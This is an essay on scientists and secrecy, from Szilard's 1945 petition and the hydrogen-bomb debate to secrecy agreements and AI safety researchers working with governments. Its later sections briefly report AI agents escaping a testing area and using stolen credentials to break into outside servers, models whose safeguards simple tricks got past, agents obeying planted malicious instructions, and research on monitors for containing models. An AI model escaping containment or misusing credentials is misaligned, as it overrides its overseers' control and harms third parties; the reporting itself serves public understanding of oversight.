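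Szilard's first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated July 3, drew 59 signatures. He softened it to win wider support, and 70 people in Chicago, including him, signed the final text of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

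### How the petition missed the President

Secrecy limited the debate to a small group and gave officials grounds for ending it. Many Manhattan Project workers could not have signed the petition because Groves had compartmentalized the work and they did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project made uranium for the bomb, 67 people signed a version of the petition. The army then stopped its circulation because the text implied that a usable bomb existed.

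At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate the petition after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure of that kind. Oppenheimer himself had just advised the government to use the bomb. He probably saw a difference between answering a question from the Secretary of War and organizing signatures, but as a result, his opinion reached Washington without those of his staff.

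Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson was still in Europe, so his assistant filed it as secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), and Truman never saw it.

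The Allies published surrender terms on July 26, which partly met the petition's first request. The terms did not promise that Japan could keep its emperor, and Japan did not accept them. Truman had not read the petition, so it could not have been his reason for issuing the terms.

Truman learned about the bomb from a few people. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his first full briefing, from Stimson and Groves in April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report, and Truman complained that he didn't like to read papers. On July 25 Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks he believed this, though most scholars doubt it. If Wellerstein is right, Truman badly needed to hear from someone like Franck, who had called the bomb an indiscriminate way to destroy civilian life.

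Stimson had the access that the Chicago scientists lacked. Groves had wanted to bomb Kyoto, Japan's old capital, first, but Stimson repeatedly urged Truman to take it off the target list, and Truman agreed. Advice from inside the project saved the city. But Stimson was a cabinet member and Groves's superior, and he wanted to change only the target.

Some signers may have suffered for their protest. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted one.

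### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 physicists had a regular place in government. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to rush to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

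Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, and none would endorse the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Once a design worked, its builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap fuel. The committee concluded that such a bomb could not be confined to military targets.

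Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi's opposition depended more on what the Soviets did. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

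None of them was a pacifist. In the same report they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and a study of how to make more nuclear explosive. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi favored work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it again in the autumn of 1949. A skeptic in Washington could reasonably have doubted that their latest opinion would last.

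This time the advice went up the chain of command. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commissioners decided they could not settle the question themselves and referred it upward with the committee's report attached. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead. The Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) quotes his explanation that, as commander in chief, he was responsible for the country's defense. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon followed.

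Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in "The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb" (Scientific American, 1975) that the committee had been "basically correct". He had to guess what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had held back, but the committee plainly failed to stop the weapon.

Other physicists got what they wanted. Lawrence campaigned for the Super, and Teller successfully lobbied for a second weapons laboratory. So insiders could change a weapons program, most easily when they pushed for something a frightened government already wanted.

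### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and the following spring a board held a hearing on whether he was a security risk. The charges included his old ties to Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, questioned him closely about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that when Robb asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash program, Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program."

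The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and in June 1954 the commission agreed, four to one. The commissioners cited his character and associations, and denied that they were punishing his opinions. They had some evidence on character, because he admitted lying to security officers during the war. But the government had known about the lies for years and still kept him as its leading adviser on nuclear weapons. Galison and Bernstein write that his opposition to the bomb was used against him in the investigation.

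After losing his security clearance in 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm set the clearance decision aside because the process had been unfair.

The others who had signed the 1949 advice kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, though James Conant, the president of Harvard, may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences over the advice. Still, a younger physicist watching the hearing would have learned that the government could take confidential advice and, five years later, have a hostile lawyer use it against the person who gave it.

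### The test ban of 1963

Physicists had more success with nuclear testing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. In 1958 its members told him that a ban on nuclear tests would serve American interests. Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect violations. Teller argued that the Soviets could cheat, but President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept pressing for a ban.

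In 1963 Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev followed part of the advice and agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, and the Soviets would not allow as many inspections as the Americans wanted, so both countries kept conducting them.

The advisers probably could not have got a treaty without public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. In 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and caused a worldwide outcry. Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth so that scientists could measure the radioactive strontium in them. The chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered the signatures of 11,000 scientists against atmospheric testing, and a Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1960 about whether Communists had helped. Then the missile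 crisis of 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The advisers do deserve credit for showing which tests could be monitored from a distance.

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Khrushchev's government signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty two years later.

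### JASON in Vietnam

JASON is a group of scientists, at first mostly university physicists, who have worked on secret problems for the Pentagon since 1960, mainly in the summer. Four of them, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* in March 1967. Dyson later recalled hearing a well-connected military man suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing.

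The four argued almost entirely on military grounds, so an officer with no moral objection to nuclear weapons could accept their case. Small nuclear weapons would do little against troops scattered in a forest, and by their estimate, cutting the enemy's supply routes would take about 3,000 of them a year. American forces, crowded into large bases, would be much better targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the enemy similar weapons.

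The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it is hard to know whether the study was part of the reason. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara already opposed using them, and at most the physicists gave officials who were already reluctant a better argument. Even after the study, in early 1968, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a small group to consider using nuclear weapons to defend the marine base at Khe Sanh, but Washington told him to stop.

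JASON had a much more obvious effect with a 1966 proposal. Its members had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was failing to stop supplies from reaching the south. They proposed a barrier of mines and small sensors that aircraft would drop along the supply trails in Laos. The sensors would pick up sounds and vibrations from passing trucks and people, and aircraft would then attack whatever the sensors detected. McNamara took up the plan within weeks and spent heavily on it.

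Many of the scientists had hoped the barrier would replace the bombing of the north and make it easier to end the war. But that bombing continued into 1968, and the air force used the sensors to direct an increasingly heavy bombing campaign in Laos. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped lead the study, cut his ties with the Pentagon over the war in 1968. In 1971, the *Pentagon Papers*, a leaked official history, revealed JASON's part, and protesters then disrupted its members' lectures and occupied a physics building at Columbia University.

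In this case the Pentagon followed the scientists' advice and built a device that would probably not have existed without it. But it did not give up the bombing in exchange, and the scientists had no way to make it do so.

### Going public about missile defense

In 1967, as Republicans accused him of falling behind, President Johnson decided to build a defense against ballistic missiles. His science advisers had already told him that an attacker could easily defeat it and that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two of the government's senior advisers, then explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other tricks could confuse the system's radars. They could do this without revealing secrets because any country able to build long-range missiles could work out the same tricks.

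Von Hippel describes how Garwin and Bethe found an audience. The Pentagon planned to put the interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads, in the suburbs of cities such as Boston and Chicago. Residents protested, and members of Congress who wanted to understand the controversy could read Garwin and Bethe. The Senate invited critical scientists to testify, and in 1969 the system survived a Senate vote only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. President Nixon decided to bargain it away. A 1972 treaty and its 1974 amendment limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each, at a single site in each country.

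Some of the credit belongs to suburban residents who did not want warheads near their homes. Soviet leaders also had to change their minds. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attributed the treaty partly to informal talks between American and Soviet scientists. Von Hippel has some reason to think well of such talks because he took part in later ones, but Millionshchikov, a participant on the Soviet side, agreed with him about these.

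### Why some advice worked

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue from the history of the atomic bomb that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. Langosco reviews their report in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2022) and accepts a weaker version, that advisers need to understand the institution they hope to influence. A commenter replied that Szilard might have succeeded if Roosevelt had lived a little longer.

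Access to leaders doesn't seem to have been enough. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to propose talking to Stalin about the bomb before an arms race began. Roosevelt seemed interested, but Churchill was furious, and the two leaders agreed to put Bohr under surveillance. Bohr had better access than Szilard did, but he was asking them to share a closely guarded secret in the middle of a war.

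The advice that worked was easier for officials to accept. Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted to know whether they could verify compliance with a test ban, and McNamara was looking for an alternative to a bombing campaign that was not working. All three were still undecided, and a technical answer could help them. Franck, however, wrote ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation, and asked the government to reconsider the purpose of a weapon on which it had spent about two billion dollars.

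Physicists also had more influence when people outside the government could use the same arguments. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that many younger Manhattan Project scientists feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly. The younger scientists opened a small office in Washington and talked to reporters and members of Congress, and Congress eventually created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. They had much less access than Oppenheimer, but by then they could say publicly that the bomb existed.

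These cases may understate what insiders achieve. When a physicist privately talks a general out of a bad idea, the only record may be a classified memo, whereas a failed petition with seventy signatures is kept in an archive. But the same secrecy makes it easy for insiders to overestimate their influence, because nobody else can check it.

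## What does a secrecy agreement take from a researcher?

Before seeing any secrets, a researcher who joins an American defense or intelligence program today signs a secrecy agreement. In it she accepts the kind of official control that kept Szilard's petition from President Truman, and much of that control lasts for the rest of her life.

### The forms

To see classified information, a researcher signs Standard Form 312, the government's general nondisclosure agreement. She promises to "never divulge classified information to anyone" unless she has checked that the person may receive it or has written permission. To see sensitive compartmented information, a more restricted category that covers some material about intelligence sources and methods, she also signs Form 4414. She must then submit for review any writing, including fiction, that contains such information or describes the activities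 that produce it. Both forms bind her during her employment "and at all times thereafter" (*Edgar v. Haines*, Fourth Circuit, 2021).

Form 312 warns that a researcher who breaches it can lose her clearance, her job and any money she earns from the disclosure, and can be prosecuted. It also states that it does not cancel her right to communicate with Congress or to tell an inspector general about lawbreaking, mismanagement or a danger to public safety.

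Under prepublication review, people who have held certain clearances must submit their writing to the government before anyone else sees it. Each agency adds its own rules to the forms. The Fourth Circuit described those of four agencies as they stood in 2021:

| Agency | What authors must submit | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on subjects where the author had classified access | 30 days as a rule, longer for long or complex work |
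| Department of Defense | Official information about military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" to the department | Authors should send articles 10 working days before publication, and books 30 |
| National Security Agency | Anything that might contain information the agency has not approved for release | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, as priorities and resources allow |

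The Pentagon's rule could easily cover a paper on how language models fail under attack if its author learned something relevant in a Pentagon test, even if the paper never mentions the test.

### A book with no secrets in it

Frank Snepp worked for the CIA in South Vietnam and later published a book about it, *Decent Interval*, without showing the agency the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book revealed nothing classified. The Supreme Court majority still ruled against Snepp in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), holding that he had broken the trust he accepted when he signed his agreement in 1968 and that the government could take all his profits. He had already received about $60,000. He also had to submit his future writing for review.

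The majority reasoned that a former agent cannot know which harmless-looking detail will lead an enemy to a source. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that friendly intelligence services were wondering whether to keep sharing information. But Turner blamed Snepp's book "and others like it", so his testimony does not show how much damage a book without secrets had done. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the agreement existed to protect confidential information and that Snepp had not revealed any. He added that Congress had never authorized such a penalty.

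Losing the profits would hardly trouble most researchers, since journals don't pay their authors. They have more reason to care about the Supreme Court's broader remark that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees' writing even if Snepp had signed nothing.

### Eleven months for a manuscript

In 2019 five former employees sued four agencies, arguing that the review system violated their freedom of speech. One was Richard Immerman, who had worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2007 to 2009 and then written a history of the CIA. The review took about six months. He appealed, and the published book restored roughly 80 percent of what the agencies had first deleted. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, waited eleven months for the agency to finish reviewing *Whistleblower at the CIA*, although it had usually cleared his earlier books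 in under two. Mark Fallon, who had worked for the same navy investigative service as Michael Gelles, said that some of the Pentagon's deletions covered material already published in unclassified congressional reports.

Timothy Edgar objected to some of the deletions in his book but accepted them all because he did not want to delay publication and wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers. An AI researcher who publishes several papers a year would have even more reason to avoid arguing with reviewers.

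The courts never tested these accounts, because the case ended before trial. The Fourth Circuit held that the system was a reasonable way to protect secrets and that the five had given up much of their right to complain when they signed. It said that authors submit a great deal and reviewers delete only a little. It also accepted that agencies may delete facts the public already knows, because a former official can confirm a rumor by repeating it. The agencies' deadlines are only targets, but the judges found too little evidence of delay to strike down the system. They did not decide whether any particular deletion was lawful, so an author can still challenge one.

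The ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring it. The institute says the review process now restricts millions of people for life, and it called on Congress to narrow the rules. The Intercept (2019) found that the agencies processed thousands of submissions under vague rules that varied from one agency to another, and that some reviews took years.

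The rule about public facts could be especially awkward in AI research, where outsiders often find the same flaw independently. If a university group publishes a weakness that a cleared researcher has already seen in a classified test, she may not be allowed to confirm it.

### Losing the clearance

Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state when the navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board could not examine whether the navy had good reasons for the denial. It could ask whether the job required a clearance and whether the navy had followed its procedures.

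In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that *Egan* concerned only what Congress meant in a statute, and that officials often cite it to claim much wider presidential powers. Lower courts have nevertheless read it broadly. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a woman challenge the loss of her clearance in court. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* explains that the judges treated *Egan* as requiring them to defer to the executive branch, so they would not examine the alleged retaliation.

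One recent ruling went against the government. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Zaid had lost it on President Trump's orders, a decision Ali called "retribution" for Zaid's choice of clients. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that judges may not second-guess the president on such matters, and Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* describes the argument before the appeals court. The outcome matters to researchers because a researcher with a classified complaint needs a lawyer who can legally hear it.

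The government can therefore end a cleared researcher's career in the field without having to prove to a judge that she did anything wrong, as it ended Oppenheimer's career as an adviser.

### What the government may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and Presidents Trump and Biden kept, limits what officials may classify. They may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or an agency. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If they seriously doubt that information needs protection, they should leave it unclassified. The order also encourages people with access to challenge a marking they think is wrong, and forbids agencies to punish them for it.

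The ban on hiding mistakes is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the official's motive. A report that an expensive targeting system doesn't work will embarrass whoever bought it, but it may also tell an enemy how to defeat the system, so an official who wants to avoid the embarrassment can keep the report secret and cite only the security risk.

Fundamental research has separate protection under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. The directive covers basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under it, federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any results it needs to control. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and the Pentagon did so in 2010. The directive helps a professor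 with an open grant far more than a staff scientist whose laboratory results are already classified.

Both documents express presidential policy, and a president can replace either without asking Congress. A researcher should check the current text before relying on them.

### Whom can she tell?

In this version of the earlier example, the researcher whose software confuses civilian vehicles with hostile ones in dust is a civilian employee of the army. The software is an AI model, and her result is secret.

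She can start with her superiors and the commander who wants to use the model, if they have the right clearances and need the information for their work. She should put the result in writing, including how often the model failed and under what conditions. She can also ask them to send it to the Pentagon's operational test office, which reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. She might also challenge the classification, though in this case the army has a good reason for it. Her best hope would be permission to warn other units in general terms.

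If her superiors ignore her, she can take the whole result to the Pentagon's inspector general, though the law does not require her to try them first. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids the army to punish her for reporting what she reasonably believes is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The Act may not cover her report, because it generally excludes disagreements with policy decisions that officials have the authority to make, and the commander may lawfully accept the risk. It is also uncertain whether villagers abroad count as the public.

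The inspector general's independence matters a great deal here. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. That September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back.

Next she can go to Congress. The act protects an army civilian who gives a congressional committee classified evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the information did not originate in an intelligence agency and reveals no intelligence sources or methods. She would still have to use a secure channel and speak to staff with clearances. If she worked for an intelligence agency, she would normally go through the inspector general first under a 1998 law. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Other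 laws cover employees of contractors.

If the army takes away her clearance in retaliation, it breaks the law, and she can appeal within the executive branch. But after *Egan*, she can't count on a judge to restore it.

Giving the result to a newspaper is a crime. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each offense, and courts do not accept public interest as a defense. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a single report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, was sentenced to more than five years. A reporter may also be unable to protect a source's identity. In November 2026 the Fourth Circuit stopped the government from obtaining a broad set of journalists' LinkedIn records in a leak investigation. The judges called the search "overbroad" and said it would expose sources unrelated to the case, according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump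 Setback in Leak Probe* (2026). Raw Story's *Appeals court shreds Trump DOJ’s secret bid to unmask confidential sources* (2026) reports that the secret orders covered 18 months. The ruling makes it harder for investigators to search for a leaker, but it does not protect a leaker they find.

She would have more protection if the result were sensitive but not classified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to cut overnight missions to save money on hotels. His agency fired him for revealing what its regulations called sensitive security information. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2015 because the Whistleblower Protection Act removes protection only when a statute prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy.

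A journal is the least promising place to report the classified result itself. She could write a more general paper, perhaps using public images to show that models of this type fail in dust, and submit it for prepublication review. The reviewers can object if they think her choice of topic reveals the classified result.

### Science that nobody can check

Secrecy may also leave mistakes uncorrected, including the researcher's own. Her model may have failed because a camera was badly calibrated, and an outside group might discover this within a week by repeating the test. A colleague's classified report that the model is safe may likewise rest on too few trials.

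Secret research can still get some review. Peacock and colleagues pointed out that the military and intelligence agencies have their own universities, institutes and peer-reviewed publications. Reviewers there can read data that outsiders can't. But far fewer people can check the work, and many of them depend on the same sponsor. Members of the anthropologists' commission could not agree on how open such work has to be.

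Secrecy also hides who gave a warning. If the software leads soldiers to fire on a family in a dust storm, an investigator with a clearance may find the researcher's memo warning of the problem. The family won't see it, and neither will other researchers deciding whether to take a similar job. Under the classification order, historical records are generally declassified after 25 years, with exceptions. Until then, outsiders can't check the record if a commander says that nobody foresaw the problem, or if a researcher who kept quiet says privately that she objected.

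### Secret tests of AI models

Some findings about AI models should stay secret, at least for a while. A criminal who learned the words that switch off a model's safeguards could use them within minutes. A detailed account of which weapon-making steps a model can explain would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon. Even a list of failed attacks would save an attacker time.

These reasons apply more strongly to the method of an attack than to the fact that a model is vulnerable. They also weaken once a company has fixed the flaw, or if attackers can easily find it by experimenting with a public model. In that case secrecy mostly keeps the information from hospitals, companies and other users who might have chosen a safer product.

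The UK AI Security Institute has tried publishing results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five models it had tested, which it identified only by code names. Readers learned how widespread the weakness was, but not which products to avoid. The institute publishes many of its results and often does name the models. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

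The American government has been less open about its more recent arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working out secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing advanced models. An attacker learns much less from a framework than from a working attack. The government could publish which risks it tests for, who decides whether a model passes and what happens if it fails, while holding back the test questions.

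Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one. A government researcher who thinks a test is too weak also has no published standard to cite.

### The company's secrets

A researcher who tests commercial models for the government often has to keep the company's secrets as well. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority, even if it isn't classified. Researchers at the companies sign confidentiality agreements, and breaking one usually leads to dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prison. However, a 2016 law allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

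The limits of company confidentiality became a subject of public debate in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

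In an accident that July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing area and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals was discouraging other employees from speaking freely. Balesni believed that the company fired them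 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

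A company that gives outside investigators access to its systems has good reason to control what they receive, because a careless message could reveal a security flaw or another customer's data. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The researchers' worry about their colleagues is plausible either way, because an employee who doesn't know which message to METR broke the rule may send fewer.

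American law only partly protects such employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose protections took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers who report security weaknesses or lawbreaking, but Congress did not pass it that year.

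The California law covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so this law probably wouldn't protect an employee who takes a concern there without the company's permission.

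## On what terms do AI safety researchers now work for governments and militaries?

An AI safety researcher who wants to work on national security in 2026 has three main options. She can test models for a government institute. She can join a defense or weapons agency, or a project that her company runs with one. Or she can work for a company that sells its models for classified use. Her choice affects how much she can see and who can overrule her.

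### Testing models for a government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to a technology minister rather than the military. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Both test companies' models, mainly under voluntary agreements, and work with intelligence agencies. Neither is itself an intelligence agency or a regulator.

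Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. His *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he prepared to leave, describes how the work varies with the risk. Companies already have safeguards to stop people from using a model to make biological weapons, so AISI can try to break them. When AISI began studying how to contain a model that acts against its developers' wishes, no company had defenses to attack, so one AISI team built a defense and another tried to get past it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

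Irving calls AISI his favorite job to date. In his first few days he helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He used to think that most of the safety research he cared about had to happen inside AI companies, and now calls that "a bad take". He also says that technical research often informs important policy choices behind the scenes, though readers have to take this on trust. A junior tester might describe AISI differently, since Irving was a senior official with unusual access and was using the essay to recruit people, including his own successor.

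Most researchers at Britain's AISI are civil servants, so they have a written code of conduct, which most of their field lacks. The Civil Service Code forbids them to "ignore inconvenient facts" when they advise ministers, and they can take a complaint to an independent commission. The code also forbids them to obstruct a policy once ministers have decided on it. If a researcher finds that a model's safeguards fail, she must report it plainly. If ministers decide to use the model anyway and she can't accept that, the code expects her to resign.

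Both institutes publish test results, but they depend on companies for early access to new models, so they have a reason to avoid publishing anything that might lead a company to stop cooperating. CAISI's papers also go through its parent agency's internal review.

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. In February of that year Britain replaced the word with "security" and announced that its institute, AISI, would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The change seems to have done alignment researchers little harm. Irving describes continuing work on alignment and loss of human control, and AISI still studies large-scale effects on society.

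The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI kept the job of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may well be sound, but a CAISI researcher's employer would be much less pleased if she found the same weakness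 in an American model.

### Working for a weapons agency

Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, for its systems, it and its cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A tester on the Pentagon's staff can therefore learn things about a model that are unavailable to its developer.

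In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to about 45, saying that it was doing redundant work. A researcher who finds that her software fails in dust could still send her result there, but fewer people would be available to look into it.

Other researchers stay at a company and work with a weapons agency. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to find out whether Claude could help someone build one. NNSA's experts know which questions a bomb maker would need to ask, which most company engineers don't. In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, a program that scans conversations with Claude and tries to distinguish weapons work from harmless conversations, such as a student asking about reactors.

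NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier. In early tests on invented conversations, the classifier caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. The project's aim of keeping people from making weapons is easy to defend. But an engineer without access to the underlying secrets can't judge whether the list is complete, and has to rely on the agency for that.

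### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

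That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this a general policy. His memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any purpose it considers legal.

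Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its users intended.

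On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called these concerns "understandable", but still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that the company was both dangerous and essential.

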